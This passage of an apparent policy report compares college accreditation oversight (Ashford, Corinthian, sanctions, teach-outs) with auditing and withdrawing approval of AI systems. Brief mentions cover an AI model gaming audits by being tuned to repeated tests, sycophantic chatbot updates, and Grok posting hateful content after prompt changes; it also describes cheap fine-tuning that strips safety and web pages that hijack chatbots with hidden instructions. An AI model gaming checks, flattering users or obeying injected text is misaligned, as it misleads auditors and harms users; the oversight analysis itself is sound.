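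Bridgepoint renamed the college Ashford University, kept the campus open and built a national online university on its accreditation. By the fall of 2010 the company had about 77,000 students, nearly all of them at Ashford and nearly all online. Enrollment had multiplied by about 2.7 each year, on average.

The commission knew about the sale and let the accreditation continue under the new owner. In 2006 it evaluated the university and reaffirmed its accreditation for ten years. Most of the growth came after that. The next full evaluation was not due until 2016, and enrollment growth was not on the federal list of substantive changes. It still isn't, though accreditors have to monitor growth in other ways.

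Growth was the change that mattered most at Ashford. Something that works for 300 students, such as a registrar who knows everybody, may not work for 77,000. If the commission had required a new review every time enrollment doubled, it would have carried out seven between the purchase and the fall of 2010, or about one every eight months.

A Senate committee held a hearing on Bridgepoint in March 2011. Its staff had found that 84 percent of the students who started associate degrees at Ashford in 2008–09, and 63 percent of those who started bachelor's degrees, had left by the middle of 2010. An accreditor that saw figures like these in 2009 would have had good reason to visit. They don't prove that the teaching was bad, since Ashford enrolled many working adults, who may have left for other reasons.

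Accreditors did become stricter. In June 2010 the Higher Learning Commission refused to transfer the accreditation of Dana College, in Nebraska, to a group of investors, partly because they planned to move away from its residential mission. Dana closed within weeks. The refusal may well have been right, but the closure hurt students and staff, which explains why an accreditor might prefer to approve a sale and hope it works out.

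Ashford then applied to the Western Association of Schools and Colleges, which covered California, where Bridgepoint had its headquarters. The association turned Ashford down in July 2012, citing the small number of full-time faculty and the withdrawal of about 128,000 of some 240,000 students over five years. Ashford hired more faculty, applied again and won accreditation in 2013.

A second accreditor examined Ashford as a mature online university, found serious faults and made it fix some of them, but did not stop the conduct that later brought Ashford into court. In March 2022 a California judge found that Ashford and its parent, by then called Zovio, had misled students about costs, financial aid, credit transfers and the careers their degrees would lead to. The judge ordered them to pay $22.4 million, which an appeals court reduced to $21.4 million in 2024. In January 2025 the Department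 of Education canceled $4.5 billion in loans for more than 261,000 former students, citing misrepresentations between 2009 and 2020.

Much of the deception at Ashford took place in recruiters' phone calls. The old college had barely needed recruiters, but Ashford's business depended on them. A review after a major change has to start with what is new, so a review of Ashford needed to include listening to those calls as well as counting the professors.

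AI companies also buy one another. If an auditor has certified a small company's medical chatbot, a larger company could buy it, keep the name and the certificate, and offer the chatbot to a thousand times as many people. The certificate should lapse when control of the company changes unless the auditor confirms it, and a large increase in users should count as a change even if the software stays the same.

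### Europe's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act's counterpart to a substantive change is a "substantial modification", after which a high-risk AI system needs a new assessment. A substantial modification is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, the purpose changes if a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and then adapts it to choose employees for dismissal. Monthly retraining is not a substantial modification if the software does it in the way the company described in its original documents.

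The definition depends on effects, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping each change technically small. But it is hard to decide what the effects are. Where developers assess their own systems, the same company decides whether a change is substantial and does the new assessment if it decides that it is. A company about to launch a product will be tempted to decide that the change isn't substantial.

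A firm that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the original developer's legal duties for it, which at least prevents the two from blaming each other.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold for companies that further train another developer's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes responsible as the provider of a general-purpose model if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the Commission expected few companies to reach it. The duties of a company that exceeds the threshold cover only its modification.

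This criterion determines who has to comply, not whether a model needs a new review. It works well as a test of responsibility because a company can calculate the result in advance, and because it exempts thousands of small firms that adapt a model to their own documents.

The one-third computing threshold would be a very poor test of risk. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Afterward the model complied with nearly any harmful request, though the training had used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. Computing power, like the share of students who take one online course, is easy to measure but only loosely related to what might go wrong.

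The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can choose to sign, uses a test that tracks risk more closely. A signatory has to update its safety report when a change materially undermines the report's reasoning, and the code's examples include giving a model new tools. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the changed model. Whether a change undermines the report's reasoning is the right test, though the developer still decides whether a change meets it.

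### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had a similar problem. A company that improved its diagnostic software might need a new submission for each significant change, and the agency's goal for an ordinary clearance is 90 days of review time. If the software learned from new data, the company could spend much of its time waiting for clearance.

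In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve future changes in advance, as part of what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the company to test each one.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how users will get the update.
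3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might say that it will retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner. The new version must find at least 92 percent of strokes in a set of 2,000 scans never used for training, and it must do no worse than the old version on the original scanners. The company can release the new version without asking again only if it meets both conditions. Extending the software to look for tumors is outside the plan and will probably need a new submission.

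The regulator works through the hard questions once, before anyone has invested in a particular update. The company can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results, as it would be tempted to do in any report written afterward. The requirement to consider changes together also addresses a weakness that the 2026 accreditation rule will make worse.

College accreditation has a similar but more limited arrangement. A college can open more locations just by reporting them if it has a clean record, has completed one cycle of accreditation, has already won approval for two additional locations, and has shown that it can maintain quality across many sites. But this permission depends on the college's past record and general systems, whereas a medical device plan also sets a test for each new version.

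Advance plans suit some AI products much better than others. Stroke software does one task, and a hospital eventually learns whether the patient had a stroke. A general chatbot has no fixed set of tasks, and a plan to "improve helpfulness" could cover almost anything. The EU's exemption for planned changes has the same weakness, because a developer's plan may be broad enough to cover every change it later makes. An auditor should reject any planned change that doesn't come with a test the new version could fail.

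### A new prompt for the same model

Configuration drift is harder to plan for because it may not occur to anyone that the AI has changed. A developer can change a chatbot's filters, tools or system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see) in minutes, without changing the model the auditor tested.

A change to a chatbot's prompt can matter a great deal. In May 2025 someone at xAI altered the prompt for its chatbot Grok without permission, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

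Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The instructions had been active for 16 hours.

An auditor who had certified the model in June would have had nothing to correct, because the model had not changed. A compute threshold would not have triggered a review, because the change used no training compute. The 30-day reporting rule for colleges would have produced a letter a few weeks after the posts had been widely seen. Even a good prior-approval rule might have failed, since an employee had ignored the company's own approval rule in May.

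A certificate has to name the whole configuration: the model version, the prompt, the filters, the tools and their permissions, and the settings that route users to one model or another. The developer's software can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and send it to the auditor whenever the file changes. The auditor would know within minutes that the prompt was different, without reading every draft. This wouldn't prevent a bad change, but the auditor would know something had changed even if the developer forgot to mention it.

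Fingerprints show only that something has changed. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding an instruction to ignore safety rules both produce a new fingerprint, so somebody still has to decide which changes need a new review.

### Twelve updates to a bank's chatbot

Suppose an auditor has certified a bank's chatbot. It answers adult customers' questions about their accounts, has no memory of past conversations, and can't move money. The bank releases an update on the first of every month.

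If a developer submits an update every month, each update needs prior approval, and each review takes 90 days, about three reviews are always open. On March 15, the auditor is still reviewing the January, February and March versions, and customers are using the December version. Weekly updates would raise the number of open reviews to about 13, and 180-day reviews of monthly updates would raise it to six.

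The updates also build on one another. If the auditor rejects January's version at the end of March because of a new memory feature, the February and March versions contain the same feature, and much of the work on them is wasted. A rule this strict could also easily make the chatbot less safe, because a fix for a security hole has to wait in the same review queue as a minor change like a friendlier greeting.

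The auditor can do better by sorting changes according to the harm they could cause. If a change could cause a kind of harm that the last audit didn't test for, the bank needs approval. Otherwise, if it could make a harm that the audit did test for more likely, the bank can go ahead but has to rerun the relevant tests and report the results on the day of release. A thirty-day deadline would be useless, because the next version would already be out. The bank records all other changes in a log that the auditor can inspect.

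| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the opening hours of branches | Log | It creates no new risk worth testing |
| Adds a loan calculator | Report | The audit tested for wrong answers, but the tool could produce more of them |
| Adds a tool that reads outside web pages | Approve | A page can contain hidden instructions that hijack the chatbot |
| Remembers a customer's earlier questions, which the customer can see and delete | Approve | The audit never tested what it might reveal to someone sharing the account |
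| Keeps those memories for 60 days instead of 30 | Report | The risk is familiar but somewhat larger |
| Freezes a lost card when the customer asks | Approve | The chatbot can act for the first time |
| Pays regular bills without asking each time | Approve | Nobody checks a payment before it goes out |
| Opens to Spanish-speaking adults | Report | Filters may work less well in Spanish |
| Opens to account holders aged 13 to 17 | Approve | The audit covered only adults |
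| Switches to a new model from the supplier | Approve | Nearly every earlier test result is about the old one |
| Tightens a filter during an attack | Release, then report the same day | Waiting would leave customers exposed |

The table has two entries for new tools and treats them differently, so "any new tool needs approval" would be a bad rule. The decision should depend on what the tool can reach. The web reader is risky even though it only reads, because it lets strangers put text in front of a chatbot that can see a customer's account.

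If three of the year's twelve updates need approval, the auditor will have on average 0.75 reviews open instead of three. The bank should keep the features in those three updates out of its routine releases until the auditor approves them, so that other changes don't have to wait. After the auditor has approved two tools of the same type, the bank could report later ones instead of seeking approval, as colleges with a good record can do for new locations.

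The bank sorts the changes first, and it has an obvious reason to only log a change that it ought to report. The auditor should therefore pick some logged changes at random every month and sort them again. Following the stricter rule for colleges in trouble, a bank that has logged a change it should have submitted for approval could lose the right to use the faster tracks for a year. This would hurt the bank more than most fines, because every small improvement would have to wait.

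But a good record should count only for changes of the same kind. Two years of accurate answers about account balances are very little evidence that the chatbot can safely pay bills.

### Small changes add up

The remaining problem is that a series of minor updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a rule requires a review when a quarter of a product changes, and the developer replaces 10 percent of it five times. If each update is compared only with the version just before it, none reaches the limit and no review takes place. But if the five updates replace different parts, half the product is new. Even if they overlap at random, about 41 percent is new, because 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the original remains.

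If the auditor adds up the changes since the last review, the third update crosses the limit. The total is 30 percent by simple addition, or about 27 percent if the changes overlap at random. The accreditation rules provide this protection through one word, "aggregate," which will be removed with the rest of that trigger in July 2027.

The percentage of content that has changed is a tolerable measure for a degree program, where replacing ten of forty courses is a large change. It is nearly meaningless for a chatbot, because one sentence in its prompt can completely change its behavior. The auditor should add up changes in behavior instead.

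For example, suppose the certified chatbot refuses 98 percent of 1,000 requests it should refuse, and the auditor will tolerate a fall of two percentage points. Each monthly update lowers the refusal rate by one point. If the auditor compares each version with the previous month's, every update will pass, and after five months the chatbot will refuse only 93 percent. An auditor who compares each version with the certified one will stop the third update, when the rate reaches 95 percent.

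Comparing with the certified version also makes the decline easier to see. On 1,000 requests, a one-point difference between two versions could easily be luck, but a five-point difference almost certainly isn't.

The auditor needs a working copy of the certified version, including its prompt, filters and tools, for as long as the certificate lasts. Each month, the auditor can then put the same requests to that copy and to the current version. The requests have to be new each time, or the developer may gradually tune the chatbot to pass them.

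Some drift will still get through these tests, so the certificate should expire after a year, or sooner if the developer has reported, say, ten changes since the last full review. A developer can still make changes quickly, but it will need full reviews more often.

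## Withdrawing approval without abandoning the people who rely on it

If an accreditor takes no action after a college does badly in a review, students will keep borrowing to attend it. But if the accreditor withdraws accreditation, the college may close, and its current students may lose more than anyone else.

### From a warning to withdrawal

Accreditors have their own names for sanctions, but most escalate in roughly this order:

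| Step | What the accreditor does | What the college has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Names a problem and sets a date | Fix it, often while reporting on progress |
| Probation | Declares a serious failure to meet the standards | Tell its students, and file a plan for them in case it closes |
| Show-cause order | Says it will withdraw accreditation unless the college proves it shouldn't | Produce the proof by a deadline |
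| Withdrawal | Ends accreditation | Appeal, or arrange for students to finish elsewhere |

When an accreditor finds that a college has broken a standard, it sets a deadline for the college to comply. The text in the Federal Register allows up to four years or one and a half times the length of the college's longest program, whichever is shorter. For a college with four-year degrees, the limit is four years, twice what it was before 2020. A student could enroll the day after the finding and graduate before the deadline, which the accreditor can extend for good cause.

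An accreditor can skip these steps and act immediately in a serious case. It can also act against a single program or location if the problem is confined there.

A college can appeal the loss of its accreditation before the decision becomes final, at a hearing before a panel that includes no current member of the body that made the decision. At present the panel must have the power to change the decision or send it back. The 2026 rule drops that requirement because the Higher Education Act doesn't contain it, according to Penn Hill Group. An accreditor could then make its appeal panel advisory, which might give the college a better argument in court.

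The college has to try arbitration before it sues. Under the new rule, the arbitrator's decision won't bind either side unless both agree to that after the dispute has begun, so arbitration may only postpone the lawsuit.

From July 2027, the department can continue the college's federal aid until arbitration and court review are over, if stopping it would do the college immediate and irreparable harm. Losing aid would do that to almost any college that depends on it. The test concerns harm to the college, not to its students. The department can't use this power to nullify a decision that an accreditor made properly, but a lawsuit can take longer than a two-year degree, and the provision doesn't bar the college from enrolling new students in the meantime.

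### Why accreditors hesitate

A college that accepts the decision gets much less time. The current rule, eCFR's *End of an institution's participation in the Title IV, HEA programs*, says the department may let aid continue for up to 120 days if the accreditor and the state agree. The aid can go only to enrolled students who can finish within that time or transfer to another college. A 15-week semester takes 105 days, so a student with two semesters left can't finish. Once the new provision takes effect, a college will have a strong reason to sue even if it expects to lose.

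Most students whose college closes never finish. In 2022 the State Higher Education Executive Officers Association and the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center reported on about 143,000 students whose colleges had closed. Fewer than half enrolled elsewhere, and only about 37 percent of those who did earned a degree or certificate. Some would have dropped out anyway, but too many students failed to finish for an accreditor to ignore the effect of a closure.

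The accreditor may also lose in court. In July 2013 the commission that accredited California's community colleges decided to end the accreditation of City College of San Francisco, which had about 80,000 students. The city sued, and a judge blocked the decision in January 2014. The college kept its accreditation, but its enrollment fell sharply. A threat to withdraw accreditation can drive students away even if the accreditor never carries it out.

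All this makes an accreditor less likely to withdraw approval from a large college than from a small one, because closing the large one would hurt more people. A college that knows its accreditor dreads withdrawing approval also has less reason to worry about probation.

The Department of Education has the same difficulty with accreditors, and it recently chose a middle course. *ED Restricts Membership for Cosmetology Accreditor* (Moody, 2026) reports that the department's advisory committee had recommended ending recognition of the National Accrediting Commission of Career Arts and Sciences. In October the department instead barred the commission from adding members and warned of heavier penalties. Existing schools keep their access to aid, and the problem can't spread to new ones. But students at the existing schools still depend on an accreditor whose recognition the committee wanted to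 end.

### Corinthian Colleges

Corinthian Colleges kept its accreditation for years after the first public warnings and then closed in a day. At its peak in 2009–10, the chain enrolled 224,000 students and collected $1.7 billion in federal aid (Shireman, Baylor and Miller, 2016, *Looking in All the Wrong Places*).

In 2007, six years before California's better-known lawsuit, the company paid about $6.5 million to settle an earlier state lawsuit with similar claims. Several accreditors oversaw parts of the chain, and none stopped it. The false placement rates made many campuses appear to have little to correct.

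The outside auditors who checked how Corinthian handled federal aid also missed the deception. Shireman and colleagues read 20 of the auditors' 2013 reports, which contained 95 findings, nearly all about errors in calculating and paying out aid. At one Everest campus, the auditor found that staff had not properly verified the eligibility of 3 of 18 students. That exceeded the 10 percent limit, so the auditor checked 92 more files, found 3 more errors and accepted the overall rate of 6 in 110. These checks were careful, but they could not show whether recruiters were telling students the truth.

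In January 2014 the department asked for the records behind the placement rates. Corinthian didn't send them all, and in June the department put a 21-day hold on its federal aid. The company couldn't find financing to cover those three weeks. The department then released some money early and agreed to a plan under which Corinthian would sell most of its campuses and close others. Campuses for sale could keep enrolling new students.

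Shireman and colleagues call the department's steps sensible, though Shireman had been a senior official there until 2010. The demand for records certainly was sensible, but the hold, which looked mild and temporary, proved fatal, and nobody had arranged places for the students. Before a regulator suspends an organization's income, it needs to know how long the organization can survive without that income.

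Corinthian sold more than 50 campuses to a nonprofit company that guaranteed student loans, and most of them closed within a few years. It shut its remaining campuses in April 2015, giving about 16,000 students less than 24 hours' notice. Many students had credits that other colleges wouldn't accept. Taxpayers later bore the cost of $5.8 billion in canceled loans. In 2016, a California court ordered Corinthian to pay more than $1.1 billion, but the company had already been bankrupt for almost a year.

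When Corinthian failed to produce the records, the department could have stopped it from enrolling new students. Fewer people would then have needed help a year later. But a freeze would have cut the company's income and might have made it collapse sooner, so the department would have needed a plan for existing students before imposing one.

### Teach-outs

In a teach-out plan, a college lists its students and programs, explains how students will get their transcripts, and names other colleges that might take them. A teach-out agreement commits another college to taking the students, and states which credits that college will accept and what it will charge.

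The 2026 rule requires one or the other after these events:

| Event | What the college must give its accreditor |
|---|---|
| The accreditor puts the college on probation | Plan within 30 days |
| An independent auditor doubts that a private college can stay in business | Plan within 30 days |
| The department downgrades the college to provisional certification for aid | Plan within 30 days |
| The department starts checking each aid payment before releasing the money, or moves to cut aid off | Agreement |
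| The accreditor or the state withdraws approval | Agreement |
| The college decides to close and won't teach out its own students | Agreement |

Most of these events already require a plan. Penn Hill Group's comparison shows that the new rule adds the 30-day deadline, covers every downgrade to provisional certification, and requires an agreement where the current rule requires one only if practicable. Colleges will have to look for a partner earlier, but the new rule drops the criteria for a suitable partner, such as offering similar programs nearby.

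If a college can't get an agreement within 30 days, it has to explain why, and the department may demand financial protection, such as a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the college can't. The department should ask for this guarantee while the college is healthy and can provide it cheaply. Corinthian's creditors wouldn't support it for three weeks, so no bank was likely to guarantee the cost of moving its students.

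Even with a good teach-out, a student generally has to choose between finishing the program at another college and having the old loans canceled because the first college closed. Rules from 2022 would have canceled many closed-school loans without an application, but the Education Department has delayed them until July 2035, according to the Distance Education Accrediting Commission (DEAC, 2026).

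DEAC also describes a gentler option under the new earnings test. After a program first fails, the college can choose to wind the program down, and current students can keep getting federal loans for up to three more years. That is far better for students than 120 days, and it rewards colleges that close a program voluntarily.

### Four ways to act against an AI system

People can depend on an AI system too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had built their work around the old model, and some had become attached to it. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. An assessor that withdraws approval from a faulty system can't help its users by offering to restore it.

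It does have milder choices than an accreditor, because software comes in versions and its functions can be separated.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | The fault affects everything the system does, or the developer has lied | Customers have nothing to replace it |
| Suspending one deployment mode | Only one use is dangerous, such as making payments | The same fault appears in a mode that stays on |
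| Returning to an earlier certified version | An update caused the fault | The old version has a security hole that the update had closed |
| Deadline for correction | The fault is unlikely to hurt anyone before the deadline | The assessor keeps extending it |

When a new version loses approval, returning to an earlier one is often the best first response. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT too flattering, and the company began restoring the previous version three days later. The developer has to keep the old version ready to run at full scale, because an auditor's stored copy of a certified version helps with testing but doesn't provide the computing capacity to serve every customer.

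Suspension and a deadline can also work together. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, most of them by April 30, and the service returned on April 28. OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry because, unlike most colleges on probation, it was losing users every day. But the suspension gave Italian customers no time to prepare.

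### Who can impose them

An AI system can keep running after an auditor withdraws its certificate. The auditor controls only the certificate and whatever other powers the developer gave it by contract. The developer can disable a tool or restore an earlier version in minutes if it hosts the system, but it can't recall model files that people have already downloaded. The remaining remedy for those files is to warn users and act against businesses that keep using them.

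The EU AI Act gives public authorities more power. If a high-risk system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body that certified it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the developer corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. A national authority can also order the developer to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and the developer has at most 15 working days to comply. The act doesn't list returning to an earlier version as a separate remedy, but an authority could presumably accept that as a correction.

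The United States has no equally general power, though the FDA, for example, can act against medical software. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court to block a model. Until a legislature changes this, an American auditor needs a contract that commits the developer in advance to restrict or stop the system when the auditor tells it to. The auditor can check that the developer has complied by using an ordinary account.

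Customers also need protection if their auditor loses its license. Colleges whose accreditor loses recognition can keep their aid for up to 18 months while they look for another. Under the EU act, a certificate can stay valid for nine months if the authorities find no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility.

### What customers need before the agent stops

A customer needs to know what is wrong, when the agent will stop and what else could do the job. It also needs its records and settings in a form that another product can read. Unlike a college, an agent may also stop halfway through a task. If a payroll agent has paid 60 of 100 employees, the customer needs a list of the other 40 before it starts using a replacement.

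The replacement must not have the same fault that led to the withdrawal. Federal rules bar a college from taking teach-out students if it is in serious trouble itself. Similarly, a second agent built on the same faulty model would be a bad replacement, even if a different company sells it.

### A withdrawal procedure for an invoice agent

This sample procedure covers a certified agent that pays suppliers' invoices for 400 small businesses. Before certification, the developer files a fallback plan. The developer keeps the last certified version ready to run, provides a mode in which a person approves every payment, and signs an agreement with a competitor whose agent uses a different model. It also posts a bond large enough to run the restricted agent for 60 days and help customers move.

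| Stage | Trigger | What happens to the agent | Deadline | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A test result falls below the certified limit, but nobody has lost money | It runs normally | 30 days, with one extension for a new cause outside the developer's control | Public register within one business day |
| Restriction | A confirmed unauthorized payment, or a missed deadline | It takes no new customers, and a person approves every payment or the old version returns | In force within 24 hours, with 14 days to fix the fault | Register and all customers the same day |
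| Show cause | The developer misses that deadline, another unauthorized payment occurs, or the developer has hidden a change | The restrictions stay, and customers start to move | 7 days for the developer to answer, then 7 for the auditor to decide | Reasons, export instructions and a list of alternatives |
| Withdrawal | The answer is not convincing | Existing customers keep the restricted agent while they move | An end date no more than 60 days away | Register shows the date, with weekly reminders to customers who haven't moved |
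| Emergency stop | Attackers control the agent, or it loses money faster than anyone can recover it | All payments stop, but customers can still export records | One hour, from any stage | Direct messages at once, and a public explanation within 24 hours |

The developer can appeal to people who took no part in the decision, and they must answer within ten business days. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise a developer could delay them with a weak case, as the 2026 rule may encourage colleges to do. If the developer wins, the register should show that result as prominently as it showed the sanction.

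### When waiting does more harm than stopping

The date when approval ends should depend on how quickly customers are moving off the faulty agent. Each extra week spares some of them a sudden loss of service but also lets the agent do more damage. Approval should end when the expected damage from another week exceeds the disruption that week would prevent.

Suppose each business would lose $10,000 if the agent stopped before the business had found a replacement, and half of the businesses still waiting find one each week. Suppose also that the restricted agent causes expected losses of $100,000 a week.

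| Extra week | Businesses that move | Disruption prevented | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 50 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 25 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | About 12 | About $125,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | About 6 | About $62,500 | $100,000 |

The agent should stop after five weeks. If it caused $300,000 in damage a week without the restrictions, it should stop after three. The calculation also assumes that no new customers arrive. Corinthian kept enrolling students, so waiting increased the number of people a closure would hurt.

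The auditor will have to estimate the damage itself rather than rely on the developer's estimate. Damage to people who never chose the agent, such as suppliers who don't get paid, should count at least as much as disruption to its customers. If the fault could kill someone, the auditor should use the emergency stop without waiting for an estimate. And if customers are no longer switching away from the agent, perhaps because the developer has told them not to worry, another week won't reduce the disruption, so the agent should stop at once.

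After five weeks, about a dozen businesses will still have no replacement. The bond can pay for bookkeepers to handle their invoices by hand until they find one.

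## Testing whether approval predicts quality

Sanctioning a college hurts its students. An accreditor can justify this harm only if the colleges it sanctions are worse than the ones it leaves alone. Before 2014, little research had tested whether they are.

### GAO's comparison of weak and strong schools

GAO's *Higher Education* (2014) used Department of Education records of accreditors' actions from October 2009 to March 2014. In that time, accreditors issued at least 984 sanctions to 621 schools, about 8 percent of those they accredited. They put 328 schools on probation and ended the accreditation of 66, about 1 percent of all accredited schools.

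GAO matched these records to federal data on roughly 6,000 schools. It wanted to know whether accreditors were more likely to put a school on probation, or end its accreditation, if its students did badly. It looked at five outcomes:

- the share of first-time, full-time students who graduated within one and a half times the normal length of the program
- the share of new students who came back the next fall or had already finished
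- withdrawals as a share of all students who either withdrew or graduated
- the share of borrowers who defaulted within three years of starting to repay
- the share of borrowers who had temporarily stopped paying with permission.

A statistical model combined these outcomes with the growth of each school's federal aid and the problems found in the department's own reviews. GAO then compared the quarter of schools with the weakest combined scores to the quarter with the strongest. On average, accreditors were no more likely to act against the weaker schools than against the stronger ones.

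The table shows the share of schools that accreditors put on probation or terminated:

| Schools | Weakest quarter | Strongest quarter | Statistically clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit, all accreditors | 6.4% | 8.3% | No |
| Nonprofit, all accreditors | 4.5% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Public, all accreditors | 3.7% | 2.1% | No |
| Public, regional accreditors | 3.9% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Private, regional accreditors | 4.4% | 0.0% | Yes, by a looser test |
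| Private, national accreditors | 7.7% | 6.2% | No |

The average combines two groups of accreditors that acted differently. Regional agencies, which accredited most traditional colleges, acted more often against weak schools than against strong ones, while national agencies, which mostly accredited for-profit career schools, did not. Both groups acted against about 8 percent of schools near the 5th percentile for graduation rates. Near the 95th percentile, regional agencies acted against 0.2 percent of schools and national agencies against almost 10 percent.

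This is surprising, because national accreditors often set numerical minimums for student outcomes, while regional accreditors usually let colleges define success for themselves. One possible explanation is that the minimums relied on figures the schools supplied, as with Corinthian's false placement rates. National accreditors also focused more on money. In fiscal year 2012, 57 of their probations and terminations cited a school's finances and 27 cited academic quality.

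Even the regional accreditors' approval did little to help students choose a college. Among the schools they accredited, about 92 percent of those with graduation rates near the bottom went the whole period without probation or termination.

The study had two limits. The outcomes and sanctions came from overlapping years, so GAO measured whether they were correlated, not whether a sanction predicted later results. The data also covered only accredited schools. Several accreditors told GAO that refusing weak applicants was a key part of their work, and an accreditor that did this perfectly could look useless if only the schools it accredited were compared. But the accredited schools still varied, and one in twenty had a graduation rate below about 13 percent.

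### Poor teaching or poor students

Accreditors of weak schools tend to blame poor results on the students the schools enroll. An official at ACICS, an accreditor that later lost recognition, argued that the main predictor of loan default was students' economic circumstances, not the quality of their college. At a typical ACICS school, 75 percent of students received federal grants for low-income families, according to Truthout's *Who Keeps Billions of Taxpayer Dollars Flowing to For-Profit Colleges*.

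GAO tested a version of this argument by adjusting its separate analysis of each outcome for the shares of students who were low-income, Black, Hispanic, over 25 or part-time. The adjustments did not change the association between outcomes and sanctions, but they could not account for factors such as how well students had done at school or whether they were caring for children. Community colleges also complained about official graduation rates, which left out their many part-time and returning students.

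It is hard to believe that teaching quality is almost unrelated to graduation, dropout and retention across the national accreditors' several thousand schools, even among schools with similar students. But that would have to be true if the accreditors were judging teaching correctly and excusing colleges whose students arrive with disadvantages.

Accreditors did better on finances. Both kinds were more likely to act against schools in weak financial condition, which is easier to measure. One national accreditor employed a full-time analyst to assess it. But the federal measure of financial health predicted only half of the school closures from 2010–11 through 2015–16, according to GAO's *Higher Education* (2019).

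GAO suggested in 2014 that the department compare sanctions with student outcomes when it renews an accreditor's recognition. Department officials objected that reading the reasons for sanctions would take too much work. GAO had just read a full year's notices, a little over 100 of them, each a few paragraphs long. By August 2023 the department was using a database of accreditors' actions to choose which college files to inspect, and GAO counted its recommendation as implemented. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether an accreditor sanctions the right colleges.

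### Later counts of accreditors' actions

Later studies mostly reach the same conclusion, though some of their headline numbers need careful interpretation. College 101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors* covered roughly 40,000 accreditor actions from 2012 to 2021. Fewer than 3 percent disciplined a college for poor outcomes or weak programs. Many of the rest were presumably routine renewals, so even a strict accreditor's disciplinary actions would be a low percentage of its total.

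Cooper's commentary *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges* gives a better figure from the same research. Of 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40 percent, accreditors disciplined 83 over quality in ten years, or about 7 percent. Most of the colleges disciplined over outcomes were small certificate schools, especially beauty schools. Cooper, who once worked for College 101 as a paid consultant, puts the total number of actions at nearly 32,000. The difference shows how much the count depends on what a researcher considers an action.

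Accreditors also differ greatly in how often they use serious sanctions. Flores (2016), in *Watching the Watchdogs*, compared ten of them from 2010 through 2015. The Higher Learning Commission seriously sanctioned 2 percent of its colleges, and the Accrediting Council for Continuing Education & Training 50 percent. In June 2011, two accreditors each placed a college under serious sanction. Infotech Career College was no longer under sanction three months later, while Mountain State University lost its federal aid within about a year and closed. Flores doesn't argue that either decision was wrong. Because the accreditors were judging different colleges, neither these two cases nor the range of rates proves that they would disagree about the same college.

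Outcomes after a sanction are just as hard to interpret. Among colleges on serious sanction whose outcomes are known, national accreditors withdrew accreditation from 18 percent and regional accreditors from 7 percent (Center for American Progress, 2018). The other colleges may have fixed their problems, or their accreditors may have lost the will to act. Regional accreditors also reviewed four-year colleges that graduated 25 percent of students or fewer and two-year colleges that graduated 15 percent or fewer, but the review led to no immediate sanctions, according to a separate Center for American Progress report (2018).

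Accreditors have since started to use outcome data more, through dashboards, public reports and comparisons between similar colleges. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* compared colleges whose accreditors had adopted such practices with colleges whose accreditors had not yet adopted them. At four-year colleges, retention rose by 0.5 percentage points (about 30 students at an average college) and loan defaults fell by 0.4 points, but the gains tended to fade.

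Even these small effects are uncertain. The main analysis covers decisions by only six accreditors but treats thousands of colleges as independent tests. The study also dates one accreditor's internal dashboards to 2018 in its text and to 2021 in its model.

Researchers can learn more from the formal letters in which accreditors record their decisions. Ithaka S+R's *What Commission Action Letters Reveal* (2026) uses these letters to identify the most common problems at colleges and the priorities that shape accreditors' decisions.

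### One accreditation, two versions of a course

None of these studies separates online teaching from the rest. The best comparison comes from one large for-profit university that taught the same courses online and in classrooms, with the same syllabus, textbook, assignments and grading rules, and about the same class sizes. *Virtual Classrooms*, by Bettinger, Fox and colleagues, uses its records on more than 230,000 students and 750 courses from 2009 to 2013. An earlier version, *Changing Distributions* (2015), identifies the university as DeVry University.

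Simply comparing online and in-person students would mislead, because students who choose online courses are different; at this university they were older and more often women. The researchers used the fact that a student's nearest campus offered a given course in person in some terms and not in others. Students who live near the campus are more likely than distant students to take the course in person, but distance matters much less in terms when the campus doesn't offer it. They could therefore estimate the effect of taking the course online from how the gap in results between near and distant students changed from term to term.

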